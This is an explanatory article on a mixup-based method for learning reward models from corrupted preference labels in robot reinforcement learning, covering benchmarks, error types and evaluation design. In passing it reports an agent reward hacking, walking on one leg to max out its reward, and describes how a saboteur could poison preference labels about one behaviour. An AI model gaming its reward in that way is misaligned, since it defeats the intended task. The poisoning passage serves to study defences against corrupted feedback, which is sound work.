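# Mixing Corrupted Preferences: mixup for reward learning from faulty comparisons

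## Learning a reward from comparisons, and what wrong labels do to it

In ordinary reinforcement learning, a programmer writes a reward function, which assigns a number to each action in each state, and an agent, such as a simulated robot, learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as it can. In preference-based reinforcement learning, a person instead compares pairs of short clips of the agent's behaviour and judges which is better. A neural network called the reward model learns to score states and actions so that the scores agree with these judgments, and the agent trains on those scores. Labelled comparisons are few, and some are wrong. Mixing Corrupted Preferences (MCP), a method that Heo, Lee, Kim, Kwak, Park and Kim published in *Knowledge-Based Systems* in 2025, addresses both problems with mixup, which means training on weighted averages of two examples and of their labels.

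Hand-written rewards are hard to build and easy to exploit. A robot that pours drinks may need a thermal camera just to measure whether it is pouring. Agents also find ways to score highly without doing the intended task, a failure called reward hacking (Abdelkareem, Shehata and Karray, 2024, *Advances in Preference-based Reinforcement Learning*). In *PEBBLE* (Lee, Smith and Abbeel, 2021), a simulated two-legged figure called Walker earned the maximum score on the benchmark's own reward while walking on one leg. After 200 comparisons from human trainers (the authors themselves), it walked on both. *PEBBLE* uses comparisons because people struggle to put a reliable number on a clip of behaviour and find it much easier to say which of two clips is better.

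### The training loop

The agent acts under its current policy, the rule it uses to pick actions, and the program stores every state and action in a buffer. At set intervals, the program draws pairs of segments (short stretches of states and actions) from the buffer, and the labeller picks the better segment of each pair. Segments are 50 steps long in the walking tasks of *B-Pref* (Lee, Smith and colleagues, 2021), a benchmark for these methods. The program adds the new labels to the old ones and refits the reward model to all of them, and the agent resumes training on the new scores. The cycle repeats until the label budget runs out.

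The program can choose the pairs at random, or it can look for pairs that should teach the reward model more, usually by training several reward models and asking about the pairs on which they disagree most. Lee and colleagues found that this second method worked better than random choice on Quadruped-walk, a task with a four-legged body, but made no difference on the easier Walker and Cheetah tasks.

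The Bradley–Terry model, a formula from 1952 for paired comparisons, connects labels to scores. Write R(A) for the sum of the reward model's scores over every step of segment A. Then

P(A preferred to B) = exp R(A) / (exp R(A) + exp R(B)) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(R(A) − R(B))))

The right-hand side is the logistic function of the difference in summed reward. Only the gap between the two sums matters, and a gap of zero gives a probability of one half. Training adjusts the reward model to lower the cross-entropy loss,

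loss = −[ y log P(A preferred to B) + (1 − y) log P(B preferred to A) ]

where y is 1 if the labeller chose A, 0 if the labeller chose B, and 0.5 for a tie.

Suppose the reward model gives A a total of 3 and B a total of 1. The gap is 2, so P(A preferred to B) is 0.88. The loss is 0.13 if the labeller chose A and 2.13 if the labeller chose B by mistake. The slope of the loss matters more, because it sets how far the next training step moves the model. The slope with respect to the gap is P − y, where y is 1 if the label favours A and 0 if it favours B. This gives −0.12 for the right label and 0.88 for the wrong one, so the wrong label's slope is over seven times as large. The ratio is the exponential of the gap, so the better the model has learned a distinction, the more a false label sets it back.

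### PEBBLE

Much of the work on wrong labels starts from PEBBLE, which Lee and colleagues designed to learn more from each comparison. An untrained agent moves at random, which gives a labeller little reason to prefer one clip to another. PEBBLE therefore has the agent explore before labelling begins. For the first 10,000 steps it rewards only novelty, measured as the logarithm of the distance from a state to its k-th nearest neighbour among the stored states. By the first round of labelling, the buffer holds a range of movements worth comparing.

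PEBBLE trains the agent with soft actor-critic, an algorithm that reuses stored experience and so needs less new simulation. The stored rewards come from earlier versions of the reward model, so each time the model changes, PEBBLE relabels all the stored experience with the new model's rewards. On Quadruped-walk with 1,400 comparisons, relabelling improved performance significantly, and exploration improved it further. With that many comparisons, PEBBLE matched an agent trained on the true reward.

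Relabelling can hurt as well as help when labels are wrong, because an error in the reward model spreads at once to everything the agent has stored. The benchmark runs in *PEBBLE* did not test this, because a script that never made mistakes supplied the labels.

### What a 10% error rate did

*B-Pref* appeared later in 2021 and replaced the perfect script with a set of simulated teachers. A simulated teacher is a program that labels pairs from the task's true reward, with errors added on request. Alongside an Oracle that always names the segment with more true reward, the benchmark has five flawed teachers, each with a single fault:

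- Mistake flips the correct label with a probability of 10%.
- Stoc draws its answer at random from the Bradley–Terry probabilities of the true reward, so its answers on close pairs are near coin tosses.
- Myopic discounts earlier steps by a factor of 0.9 per step. In a 50-step segment the last ten steps carry about two thirds of the weight.
- Skip throws a pair out if neither segment earns more than a threshold.
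- Equal declares a tie if the two totals lie close together.

Lee and colleagues ran PEBBLE and an older method, PrefPPO, with all six teachers on two walking tasks and two robot-arm tasks, ten runs each. They divided each agent's return by the return of an agent trained on the true reward. Both methods did fairly well with Oracle, Skip and Equal, and often poorly with Mistake and Stoc, the teachers that can label the worse segment as better. Researchers in this area call such labels "corrupted". The result prompted much of the later work on robustness.

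*B-Pref* shows its scores only as charts. Metcalf, Sarabia and colleagues (2024) reran PEBBLE with the benchmark's code, using ten runs per condition as *B-Pref* did, and published the numbers in *Sample-Efficient Preference-based Reinforcement Learning with Dynamics Aware Rewards*. A score of 1 means the agent did as well as one trained on the true reward.

| Task | Labels | All correct | 10% wrong |
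|---|---|---|---|
| Quadruped-walk | 2,000 | 0.94 | 0.55 |
| Quadruped-walk | 500 | 0.56 | 0.48 |
| Walker-walk | 500 | 0.74 | 0.61 |
| Cheetah-run | 500 | 0.86 | 0.84 |
| Button Press | 10,000 | 0.66 | 0.47 |
| Button Press | 2,500 | 0.37 | 0.21 |
| Sweep Into | 20,000 | 0.53 | 0.26 |

On Quadruped, 2,000 labels with a tenth of them wrong worked about as well as 500 correct ones. The kind of fault mattered a great deal, because false labels did harm and labels that admitted a tie did not. With 2,000 labels, the randomised teacher cut the score to 0.56 and the short-sighted one left it at 0.93, while the skipping and undecided ones raised it to 1.0 and 1.1.

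The damage varied by task, though. Cheetah hardly suffered, and the drop on Walker is smaller than the standard deviation between runs (about 0.18). These scores are averaged over the whole of training, so slow learning lowers them as well as bad final behaviour. *RIME* (Cheng, Xiong and colleagues, 2024) reports success rates on Button Press with the same 10,000 labels. PEBBLE still reached 93% when 10% of the labels were wrong, but only 22% when 20% were wrong. On that task, a 10% error rate seems to have delayed learning more than it prevented it. On Walker, where a perfect episode scores 1,000, PEBBLE's score fell more steadily, from 749 at 10% errors to 490 at 20% and 230 at 30%.

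### Why few labels and wrong labels make each other worse

If a labeller judges one pair of segments a thousand times and picks the worse segment in 10% of cases, the loss is lowest when the reward model gives the better segment a probability of 0.9, which corresponds to a reward gap of about 2.2. The errors shrink the gap but don't change which segment gets the higher reward. In practice, a labeller normally sees each pair once, so correct labels on similar pairs have to offset a wrong one. With a few hundred labels, there may be hardly any similar pairs.

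The reward model is also large enough to memorize the wrong labels. In the standard setup it has three networks, each with well over 100,000 adjustable weights, and on Walker it may have 500 labels to fit, 50 of them wrong. Cheng and colleagues note from earlier studies of image classifiers and similar systems that neural networks tend to learn general patterns first and fit the noise afterwards. Training repeatedly on a small set of labels gives the model plenty of opportunity to fit the noise.

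Errors in the learned reward also affect the agent's value estimates. This type of agent estimates the value of an action as the sum of future rewards, with each later step discounted by a further factor of γ. Cheng and colleagues prove that if the learned reward is off by at most δ on average over the situations the agent meets, the value estimates are off by at most δ/(1 − γ) on average. Their experiments use γ = 0.99, so the bound is 100δ. This is a worst case, and errors of opposite sign will partly cancel.

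An agent trained on a bad reward behaves differently, and the next pairs for labelling come from that behaviour. Later labels may therefore compare clips that a well-trained agent would never produce. Ordinary classifiers do not have this problem, because their mistakes do not affect which examples they see next. Wrong labels seem especially harmful in the early rounds. With 30% wrong labels, Cheng and colleagues saw performance drop sharply when PEBBLE switched from free exploration to learned rewards. This happened because the first rewards, fitted to a few noisy labels, erased much of what the agent had learned while exploring.

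In results from Metcalf and colleagues, having fewer labels made wrong labels more harmful on Button Press but less harmful on Quadruped. On Button Press, a 10% error rate lowered PEBBLE's score by 21% with 20,000 labels and by 43% with 2,500. On Quadruped, it lowered the score by 41% with 2,000 labels and by 14% with 500, probably because the agent learned little from 500 labels even when they were all correct.

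Collecting more labels of the same quality does not reliably solve the problem. When Cheng and colleagues doubled PEBBLE's label budget at a 30% error rate, Walker's return rose from 230 to 431, but success on Button Press rose only from 18% to 22%, even with 20,000 labels. Labels are also expensive. In *SURF*, Park, Seo and colleagues (2022) report that PEBBLE reached only about 50% success on a robot-arm task with a few hundred comparisons, even though all of them were correct.

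### Random, systematic and deliberate errors

The Mistake teacher flips labels regardless of what the clips show, which people are unlikely to do. Li, Kethireddy and Das (2026), in *Evaluating Feature Dependent Noise in Preference-based Reinforcement Learning*, define N(A, B) as the probability that a labeller gets the pair A and B wrong. N is constant across pairs when the errors are uniform random flips, and varies with the content of the segments when the errors depend on what the labeller sees. For example, two clips may look nearly alike, or the labeller may miss the detail that decides between them, such as a barely visible ball. N also varies for the Stoc and Myopic teachers, because their errors depend on the rewards in the two segments.

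Errors that depend on a pair's content can be worse for a reward model than random flips because they reinforce each other. A random flip usually contradicts the labels on similar pairs. When a labeller overlooks the ball every time, however, similar pairs get the same wrong label, and wherever N exceeds one half, more labels make the model more confident in the wrong order. Li and colleagues tested several such patterns on Walker, HalfCheetah and Quadruped at error rates from 10% to 40%. In some settings RIME, which filters out suspicious labels, did much worse than it does with uniform flips, and in most settings methods with no filter beat it. On Walker, however, flips tied to large differences in joint torque were easier to detect than random ones.

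Real labellers can also err far more often than one time in ten. Cheng and colleagues asked five students with no background in robotics to train a one-legged Hopper to do backflips, with 100 labels per run. Nearly 40% of their labels disagreed with a reward function that experts had written for the task. Some of those labels may not be mistakes, because the experts' function reflects only one view of what a good backflip looks like.

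Deliberate reversal, the remaining case, has had the least attention in this work. None of *B-Pref*'s teachers reverses labels on purpose, although Lee and colleagues warn that malicious users could teach an agent bad behaviour. The harm a saboteur does depends on who else is labelling. If the program assigns pairs at random among many people and one of them reverses every answer, this amounts to random flips at a rate equal to that person's share of the labels. A lone labeller can instead reverse only the comparisons that involve one particular behaviour, which keeps the overall error rate low but makes nearly every label about that behaviour false.

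## How to mix preference pairs and their labels

This section's description of MCP is based on papers that describe the method, and its formulas follow from the general definition of mixup. *Robust Reward Alignment via Hypothesis Space Batch Cutting* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes MCP as a method that adds linear combinations of preferences to the training data and needs no additional training. *Trust, Don't Trust, or Flip* (Hosseini, Abdolali and colleagues, 2026), which includes MCP as a comparison, also describes it as preference augmentation against corrupted labels.

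### Mixup on images with wrong labels

Zhang, Cisse and colleagues (2017) introduced the technique in *mixup*, mainly for image classifiers. The program draws two training examples at random, x₁ with label y₁ and x₂ with label y₂, and a weight w between 0 and 1. The network then trains on

x = w x₁ + (1 − w) x₂

y = w y₁ + (1 − w) y₂

In mixup, a picture blended from 70% cat and 30% dog gets the label "70% cat, 30% dog". Ordinary training constrains the network only at the examples, so a large network can memorize each label separately. Mixup also constrains the network between examples, where its output has to change gradually from one label to the other.

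To measure memorization, Zhang and colleagues replaced 20%, 50% or 80% of the training labels in CIFAR-10, which has 50,000 training photographs in ten classes, with random labels. They left the test labels unchanged. The table shows the percentage of test images the network misclassified at its best point and after 200 passes through the data.

| Labels randomized | Ordinary, best | Ordinary, final | Mixup, best | Mixup, final |
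|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 12.7 | 16.6 | 5.9 | 6.4 |
| 50% | 18.8 | 44.6 | 11.3 | 12.7 |
| 80% | 36.5 | 73.9 | 25.3 | 30.9 |

At the 20% noise level, the ordinary network reproduced more than 99% of the random labels by the end of training, while the mixup network's predictions differed from 86% of them. These results use the best mixing strength the team tried at each noise level. Mixup also beat dropout, a standard defence that switches off random units during training, and combining the two did even better at the end of training.

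Later results are less uniform. *SelectMix* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2025) argues that blending examples at random spreads wrong labels, and cites earlier work in which plain mixup lowered accuracy by 12 points on CIFAR-10 with 40% label noise. In the paper's own CIFAR-10 runs, however, mixup raised final accuracy from 64.9% to 69.5% at 40% noise, and it helped at every other noise level too. On MNIST, an easier set of handwritten digits, ordinary training with 50% noise finished at 99.3% and mixup at 71.2%, although the mixup network had reached 99.5% earlier in the run. Whether mixup helps can therefore depend on when training stops.

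*SelectMix* finds images whose label disagrees with a cross-validated prediction and blends each one with an image from the predicted class. This finished at 91.0% accuracy on CIFAR-10 with 40% noise. But random mixing finished at 89.9% once the predictions replaced the given labels, so nearly all of the gain comes from better labels rather than from the choice of partners. Newer image methods also clean the labels before mixing. *XMix* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2026) selects the labels that are probably right, replaces the rest with predictions and then applies mixup. It reaches 95.9% on CIFAR-10 with 90% noise.

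Noise levels from image studies don't carry over directly to preferences. With ten classes, a random label is right one time in ten, and the wrong labels are spread over the other nine classes. A preference label has only two values, so randomizing 20% of the labels flips about 10% of them, and at a flip rate of 50% the labels contain no information.

### The procedure for preference pairs

Each blend of two preference pairs combines four segments and two labels. One training step goes like this:

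1. Draw two labelled pairs from the stored data: pair i, with segments Aᵢ and Bᵢ and label yᵢ, and pair j, with Aⱼ, Bⱼ and yⱼ.
2. Draw a weight w from a Beta(α, α) distribution, which is symmetric about one half.
3. Average the first segments, step by step, into A = w Aᵢ + (1 − w) Aⱼ. Average the second segments in the same way into B = w Bᵢ + (1 − w) Bⱼ.
4. Average the labels with the same weight: y = w yᵢ + (1 − w) yⱼ.
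5. Let the reward model score A and B, and compute the usual Bradley–Terry cross-entropy loss against y.

All four segments must be the same length. Nothing else in the training loop has to change, and the agent still receives rewards only for real states and actions.

Write P for the model's probability that A beats B, and ℓ(P, y) for the usual loss. Since y enters that loss linearly, the loss on a blend splits into

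ℓ(P, y) = w ℓ(P, yᵢ) + (1 − w) ℓ(P, yⱼ)

In *SelectMix*, Liu and colleagues state this identity as a theorem for classifiers, but it also holds for any reward model. Each original label still contributes an ordinary loss term, with reduced weight, and both terms depend on the same prediction.

A linear reward makes the effect easy to calculate. If the score of each step is a weighted sum of the numbers that describe the state and action, then the reward difference of a blend is the weighted average of the two original differences. Suppose the reward model gives pair i a difference of 2, with label 1, and pair j a difference of −1, with label 0. Both labels agree with the model. For w = 0.7,

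mixed difference = 0.7 × 2 + 0.3 × (−1) = 1.1

The prediction is P = 0.75 and the target is y = 0.7. The slope of the loss, P − y, is only 0.05, so this blend changes the model very little.

If j's label is corrupted to 1, the target becomes 1 and the slope becomes −0.25. Pair j makes up 30% of the blend, so the false label pulls j's own reward difference towards the wrong order with a strength of 0.3 × 0.25, or about 0.075. In ordinary training, the same label would pull with a strength of 0.73, nearly ten times as much.

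That comparison somewhat overstates the benefit of mixing, because mixing weakens correct labels too. Pair j's correct label pulls with 0.27 on its own and 0.015 in the blend. A fairer measure is how much the corruption changes each pull. In ordinary training, flipping j's label changes the pull on j by 1. In the blend, it changes the pull on j by 0.3², or 0.09, and the pull on i by 0.7 × 0.3, or 0.21. Most of the change in this blend therefore falls on pair i, which had a correct label. Here it pushes i in the right direction, but with a partner labelled 0 it would push the wrong way.

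### Does mixing spread the errors?

Xie and colleagues object that false preferences can propagate through the blends and degrade learning. The arithmetic supports part of this objection, but they didn't test it on MCP. Their experiments compare their own method with a PEBBLE-style baseline.

If each label is wrong with probability e, independently of the others, then a share 1 − (1 − e)² of the blends contains at least one wrong label. That is 19% of blends at a flip rate of 10%, and 36% at 20%. Mixing therefore spreads errors to more of the training data, but each wrong label counts only in proportion to its weight. If every w is equally likely, the target of a blend is off by 0.098 on average at a 10% flip rate, compared with 0.10 without mixing, and by 0.19 at a 20% flip rate, compared with 0.20. The small reduction comes from blends in which two opposite errors partly cancel. The average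 squared error drops more, by a third, because mixing replaces a few large errors with many smaller ones.

Suppose each pair serves once as i and once as j in every pass through the data. With uniform weights, flipping its label then changes the pull on the pair itself by 2/3 on average, and the pull on its partners by 1/3 in total. The sum is 1, as in ordinary training, so mixing moves part of the damage to the partners without reducing the total. *SelectMix* (Liu et al.) has the same two coefficients in its analysis of mixup, and argues for using partners with reliable labels to eliminate the second term.

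Moving the damage can still help, because the third that reaches other pairs lands on different partners each time, often in opposite directions, and the partners' correct labels counteract it. Mixup also makes a false label harder to memorize, since the model has to reproduce the error with every partner and at every weight, rather than on a single pair as in ordinary training. Zhang and colleagues explain their results on random labels this way.

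Mixing can average out label errors only if they differ among similar pairs. If similar pairs share the same false label, their average has that error too. In the extreme case, where every label is reversed, each blended target y becomes 1 − y, and the model learns the reversed reward just as it would without mixing.

Even errors with no pattern can be too frequent for mixing to dilute. When Hosseini and colleagues ran MCP with four simulated labellers, one of whom systematically reversed its preferences, the success rate on the Sweep Into robot-arm task stayed near zero. MCP doesn't use information about who labelled which pair, so this is roughly equivalent to flipping 25% of labels at random. The failure is therefore evidence about the amount of error more than about its consistency.

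Real datasets may contain that much error or more. In *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference*, Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026) ran a tool that flags suspicious labels on five datasets for training language models, and it flagged between 1.4% and 48% of them. A flagged label may still be correct. But one of these datasets has an estimated flip rate of 39%, and if that is the true rate, 63% of blends would contain at least one wrong label.

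### How strongly to mix

The parameter α sets how evenly the two pairs contribute. At α = 1, every weight is equally likely. Smaller values put most weights close to 0 or 1, so most blends barely differ from one of the original pairs. Large values put most weights close to one half.

The best α depends on the label noise. On ImageNet without added label noise, Zhang and colleagues found improvements for α between 0.1 and 0.4, while large values made the network underfit. On CIFAR-10, their best results came from α = 8 when 20% of the labels were random and α = 32 at higher noise levels. The method in *SelectMix* worked best at α = 1. On CIFAR-10 with labels from human annotators, about 40% of them wrong, its final accuracy was 78.1% at α = 0.1, 90.2% at α = 1 and 88.6% at α = 4.

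Strong mixing can turn clear preferences into near-ties. If the two labels are opposite and w is close to one half, the target is close to 0.5, however clear the original judgments were. When the labels are evenly split between 0 and 1, half of all blends combine opposite labels, so a large α produces many of these near-ties. A reasonable search would start at α = 1 and compare settings on held-out labelled pairs. Those pairs will also contain errors, but random flips should lower the scores of good settings without usually changing which one scores highest.

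### Which segment comes first

In ordinary reward learning, "A beats B" and "B loses to A" give the same loss, so the order of the segments within a pair doesn't matter. Under mixup it does, because the order determines which segments the program averages together.

In the worked example with both labels correct, swapping the segments of pair j changes its difference from −1 to 1 and its label from 0 to 1. The mixed difference becomes 1.7, the prediction 0.85 and the target 1, which is no longer soft, although the judgments and the weight are the same. Training on the original blend lowers the mixed difference from 1.1 towards 0.85, where the prediction would match the target of 0.7. Training on the swapped blend raises the difference without limit, as training on an ordinary label does.

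A program that always stores the preferred segment first would therefore produce only targets of 1. Mixing would still reduce the influence of false labels, but it would not limit the model's confidence. Results on images suggest that this could remove most of the benefit. When Zhang and colleagues mixed only images of the same class, the test error on CIFAR-10 was 5.2%, the same as in ordinary training, compared with 4.2% for mixup across all classes. Putting the segments of each pair in random order avoids the problem.

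### Blends that could not happen

The average of two real states may be physically impossible. Suppose a robot faces 170° in one segment and −170° in the other. The two directions are only 20° apart, but their numerical average is 0°, which is almost the opposite direction. Averaging two clips of the same gait, half a cycle out of step, can produce legs that barely move while the body slides along. The reward model then trains on this sliding motion with a label meant for good walking.

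A mixed state can be possible and still have a misleading label. If the true reward peaks at a certain walking speed, a clip that is too slow and one that is too fast may average to the ideal speed, but the label still reflects two poor clips. In *Over-training with Mixup May Hurt Generalization*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2023) prove a general version of this for classifiers: mixup creates some label noise, even from perfect labels, unless the true relation between inputs and label probabilities is linear.

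Even with a linear reward, mixing two correctly labelled pairs can produce a target that favours the wrong segment, because a preference label records which segment won but not by how much. Suppose Aᵢ truly beats Bᵢ by 0.2 and Aⱼ loses to Bⱼ by 5. With w = 0.7, the mixed difference is −1.36, so the blended A should win only about 20% of the time, but the target is 70%.

*Generalization of Reinforcement Learning with Policy-Aware Adversarial Data Augmentation* (2021) had already averaged states in reinforcement learning. It blends each trajectory with a shuffled copy of itself and averages the numerical rewards along with the states. Unlike preference labels, those rewards show how large a difference is. Another option is to feed real segments into the network and average its internal activations. In Zhang and colleagues' image experiments, doing this in the early layers gave 4.4% to 4.6%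 error, nearly as good as mixing the inputs, but doing it in the later layers gave little or no improvement.

### Getting more from few labels

Blending also gives a small set of labels more variety. The program can choose two labelled pairs from 100 in 4,950 ways, and from 500 in 124,750 ways, with a new weight each time. Shen, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *Mixup Augmentation with Multiple Interpolations*, generate several blends from each draw and show that this reduces the random variation between training steps. None of these blends contains a new judgment, so the benefit has to come from the assumption that preferences change smoothly between labelled pairs. Blending can't add information about aspects of the task that the labels don't cover.

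Small datasets also make it easier to train for too long, so a reward model with a few hundred labels is at risk. In *Over-training with Mixup May Hurt Generalization*, Liu and colleagues found that test accuracy on CIFAR-10 began to fall after about 200 passes through the data with mixup, while ordinary training showed no such decline. Shrinking the dataset made the decline worse. They attribute it to noise that mixup itself creates, which networks tend to fit late in training.

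The training loss is a poor guide to when to stop training, because it cannot reach zero under mixup. Accuracy on held-out labels is a better guide. Liu and colleagues derive the minimum loss, which is 0.25 for two balanced classes and uniform weights. A reward model whose loss levels off at that minimum has fitted the blended examples perfectly.

SURF, the method of Park and colleagues, gets more training pairs from the same labels in a different way. It cuts a shorter clip from each segment of a labelled pair and keeps the label, on the assumption that a person would give the same answer if the segments were slightly shifted or shortened. The two clips have equal length but can start at different points, and every state in them comes unchanged from the original segments. The assumption fails if the cut removes the moment that decided the comparison, such as a fall in the last few steps.

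SURF also trains on unlabelled pairs. The reward model predicts which segment is better, and if its confidence exceeds a threshold, SURF treats the prediction as a label and trains on a cropped version of the pair. The threshold is 0.99 or 0.999, depending on the task, which requires a reward gap of at least 4.6 or 6.9. Each batch contains four times as many unlabelled pairs as labelled ones. On the robot-arm task where PEBBLE reached only about 50% success, SURF reached about 100% with the same number of labels.

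Cropping copies a false label at full strength onto every clip cut from that pair, whereas blending mixes it with a different pair's label each time, which reduces its weight. Pseudo-labels can add further errors, because a model that is confident in a false pattern will mislabel new pairs to match it. One could combine the methods by cropping all four segments to the same length before blending them. The confidence threshold would then need adjusting, because soft targets keep the model's probabilities away from 0 and 1, so fewer unlabelled pairs would reach 0.99.

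## Testing the method on locomotion and manipulation tasks

Researchers can test MCP by training two sets of agents that differ only in whether the reward model learns from mixed or ordinary pairs, then comparing how well the agents do the task. Many groups in this area follow Lee and colleagues' protocol from *B-Pref*. It leaves several choices open, and most of them can hide a benefit of mixing or make it seem to help when it doesn't.

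### Tasks and label budget

Locomotion tasks usually come from the DeepMind Control Suite, in which simulated bodies such as Walker, Cheetah and Quadruped learn to walk or run. Manipulation tasks come from Meta-World, in which a simulated robot arm presses buttons, opens doors or sweeps objects into a hole. A test of MCP needs both kinds of task. A 10% error rate barely hurts PEBBLE on Cheetah, so even a perfect remedy would improve almost nothing there. Manipulation is a harder test of the blended segments. If the gripper holds an object in one segment and has dropped it in the other, the average puts the object in mid-air, where the agent will never encounter it.

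*B-Pref* uses joint and object positions instead of camera images, and dense rewards, which give partial credit at every step. These choices keep other difficulties out of the comparison, but the results don't show how well a method would work with images or with a reward that comes only at the end of the task.

The title of the MCP article describes the method as both robust and feedback-efficient, and a test at a single label budget and error rate can't separate the two. If mixing helps by getting more out of a small set of labels, it should help even when every label is correct, and its advantage should shrink as the budget grows. If it helps by reducing the effect of wrong labels, its advantage should be small when labels are correct and grow with the error rate. A good test therefore tries each of several budgets at each of several error rates, including zero. The budgets also have to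 suit the task, because on Quadruped, 500 labels were too few to show much effect of errors.

Methods with the same label budget can still receive labels for different pairs. Lee and colleagues gave every method the same exploration phase and the same disagreement-based rule for choosing pairs. But mixing changes the reward models, so it also changes which pairs they disagree on. An agent trained with MCP might do better because more useful pairs were labelled. To rule this out, one can train all the methods on one fixed set of labelled pairs, as in offline learning, where the agent learns from recorded experience. Yuan, Wang and colleagues (2026) use this offline setting in *PrefMoE*. They train several reward models together to handle conflicting labels, and test on locomotion and Meta-World tasks. However, a fixed dataset removes the feedback loop between the learned reward and later comparisons.

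### Type and rate of error

Experiments usually simulate faulty comparisons by flipping each label with a fixed probability. This suits mixing, which can average out random errors, but it also flips labels on pairs with an obvious winner, where a wrong label does the most harm.

Li and colleagues show that the pattern of labeling errors can strongly affect performance. They had a vision-language model, the 7-billion-parameter version of Qwen 2.5 VL, compare images from CartPole, a task in which a moving cart balances a pole. Nearly 46% of its labels were wrong, yet the agent reached a return of −201, compared with −2,237 when labels were flipped at random at the same rate. Returns closer to zero are better. Most of the model's errors were on pairs of similar images, so the learned reward still guided the agent correctly in most states.

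In other cases, errors do more harm when they follow a pattern. With 30% of the labels wrong, Li and colleagues moved the errors onto the pairs that the reward model could barely tell apart. RIME's return fell from 473 to 182 on HalfCheetah but rose from 363 to 498 on Walker. Testing MCP with only random flips would not reveal differences of this size, and testing it on one task could be misleading about their direction.

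### Baselines and tuning

Comparing the method with plain PEBBLE shows what mixing adds, provided that everything else stays the same. An agent trained on the true reward gives a rough upper limit on performance. The test also needs a PEBBLE run with correct labels, because the gap between that run and the one with faulty labels shows how much lost performance a remedy could recover.

Label smoothing is a useful extra control. It replaces every label of 1 or 0 with a softer target such as 0.9 or 0.1 and leaves the segments unchanged. Lee and colleagues tried it in *B-Pref* and found it ineffective against wrong labels. MCP also trains on soft targets, so if MCP helps, the benefit probably comes from blending the segments along with the labels.

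Lee and colleagues tuned their settings separately for each task. MCP adds at least one setting, the mixing strength α. If the experimenter picks α by looking at the agent's true return, MCP benefits from information that a real user would not have. Choosing α using held-out preference labels that include errors is closer to actual use.

### Runs and scores

Agents trained with identical settings can perform very differently, so each condition needs several runs with different random seeds. In RIME's Walker results, the rise from 363 to 498 looks large, but single runs had standard deviations of 177 and 130, and Li and colleagues averaged five runs per condition. The standard error of the difference is therefore about 98, and a rise of this size could easily be due to chance. The fall on HalfCheetah is more than four standard errors, which is much harder to attribute to chance. If both methods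 have a standard deviation of 177, a difference must exceed about 220 points to reach two standard errors with five runs each, or about 160 with ten.

For locomotion, the standard score is *B-Pref*'s ratio, which divides the agent's return by the return of an agent trained on the true reward. Both returns are measured in true reward, because a faulty reward model can give high scores to an agent that has learned the wrong thing. For Meta-World, *B-Pref* uses the success rate. This is easy to interpret but gives no credit for partial progress, so two methods that both score zero may have learned rewards of different quality. Final scores and averages over training can also lead to different conclusions, as they did for PEBBLE on Button Press.

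*B-Pref* summarizes ten runs by their interquartile mean, which drops the best and worst quarters and averages the rest. This keeps a single odd run from skewing the result, but it can also hide the failures that wrong labels cause. If eight agents score 900 and two collapse to zero, the ordinary mean is 720 and the interquartile mean is 900. Results for a method that is supposed to be robust should therefore include the number of collapsed runs as well as the average.

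### MCP in later robotics papers

Papers that cite MCP report little about how well it performed in its original experiments. *RoDiF* (Vatsa, Xie and Jin, 2026) mentions MCP once, as an example of data augmentation, but doesn't repeat its scores or run it. Xie and Jin also worked on the batch-cutting paper that criticizes MCP for spreading false preferences.

RoDiF also handles wrong labels, but it fine-tunes diffusion policies directly on comparisons, without a reward model. These policies produce a movement by starting from random noise and refining it step by step. RoDiF treats each label as a vote on the candidate policies and accepts a policy that agrees with at least a share 1 − γ of the labels, where γ is a cautious estimate of the error rate. Ordinary training looks for a policy that agrees with every label.

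Vatsa and colleagues tested RoDiF on five robot-arm tasks. In the Avoid task, the arm has to pass obstacles on the left, the preferred side. It did so in 88% of trials after training on correct labels and in 84% when 30% of the labels were wrong. The best of three existing methods reached 69% and 71%. On the block-stacking task, RoDiF's rate fell from 52% to 41%.

Two features of the experiment make those results look better than they might be in practice. On Avoid and one other task, the team raised γ along with the true error rate, which a user would not know. They also paired every preferred trajectory with every rejected one, so each trajectory appears in many pairs and its correct labels can outweigh the flipped ones. All the baselines train without a reward model, so the results don't allow an indirect comparison with MCP either.

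### TriTrust: a trust value for each labeller

Hosseini and colleagues did run MCP, as a baseline for their own method, TriTrust-PBRL. TriTrust needs to know who labelled each pair. It learns one shared reward model and, for each labeller, a trust value a that can be positive, zero or negative. The probability that this labeller prefers segment A to segment B is

P = 1 / (1 + exp(−a (R(A) − R(B))))

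If the reward model scores A 2 points higher than B, a labeller with a = 1 should choose A 88% of the time, one with a = 0 half the time, and one with a = −1 only 12% of the time. The slope of the loss with respect to the reward gap is a(P − y). If the labeller with a = −1 chooses B, then y = 0 and the slope is −0.12, the same as if a labeller with a = 1 had chosen A. TriTrust thus turns a consistently reversed answer into a correct one. When a = 0, the slope is zero, so the labeller's answers have no effect on the reward.

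The trust values come from the same labels as the reward model. A labeller's trust value rises if they keep agreeing with the current reward model and falls, eventually below zero, if they keep disagreeing. Reversing the sign of the reward and of every trust value leaves all the probabilities unchanged, so the model could fit the data perfectly while learning the opposite of the task.

Hosseini and colleagues handle this by starting with a reward of zero everywhere and equal trust in every labeller. The first updates follow the majority, and the trust values separate afterwards. In simulations without an agent, with three reliable labellers and one reversed, this start led to the correct reward in all 200 runs. A large random starting reward did so in only 36% of runs. With one reliable labeller and three reversed ones, the zero start failed every time.

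A single trust value can't describe a labeller who is right about some things and wrong about others. In the simulations, a labeller who reversed answers at random half the time got a trust value near zero, which is sensible because those answers contain no information. But a saboteur who reverses only the comparisons involving one behaviour would probably keep a positive trust value and do the intended damage.

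### How MCP did

The comparison used four simulated labellers, each with a separate set of pairs, and ten seeds per method. Three labellers were reliable, and the fourth either reversed its preferences or answered at random.

On Sweep Into with a reversed labeller, MCP and PEBBLE stayed near zero success. TriTrust finished at about 85%, RIME at about half that rate, and an agent trained on the true reward at 100%. On Cheetah Run, TriTrust's return was about 800, while RIME, the best baseline, reached at most 570. On Door Open, TriTrust kept a high success rate while PEBBLE's fell sharply. Hosseini and colleagues report a larger gap to the baselines on this task but don't describe MCP's result separately.

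With a random labeller on Sweep Into, every method learned something. TriTrust finished closest to the true-reward agent, RIME came second after a faster start, and MCP and PEBBLE ended below both. On Cheetah Run, TriTrust's lead was smaller and appeared only in the second half of training.

The results with a reversed labeller are weak evidence of how well MCP serves its intended purpose. Hosseini and colleagues designed the test around the problem that their own method, TriTrust, solves, and they acknowledge that under reversal both MCP and RIME are "operating outside their design intent". TriTrust also uses the labellers' identities, which the other two methods ignore.

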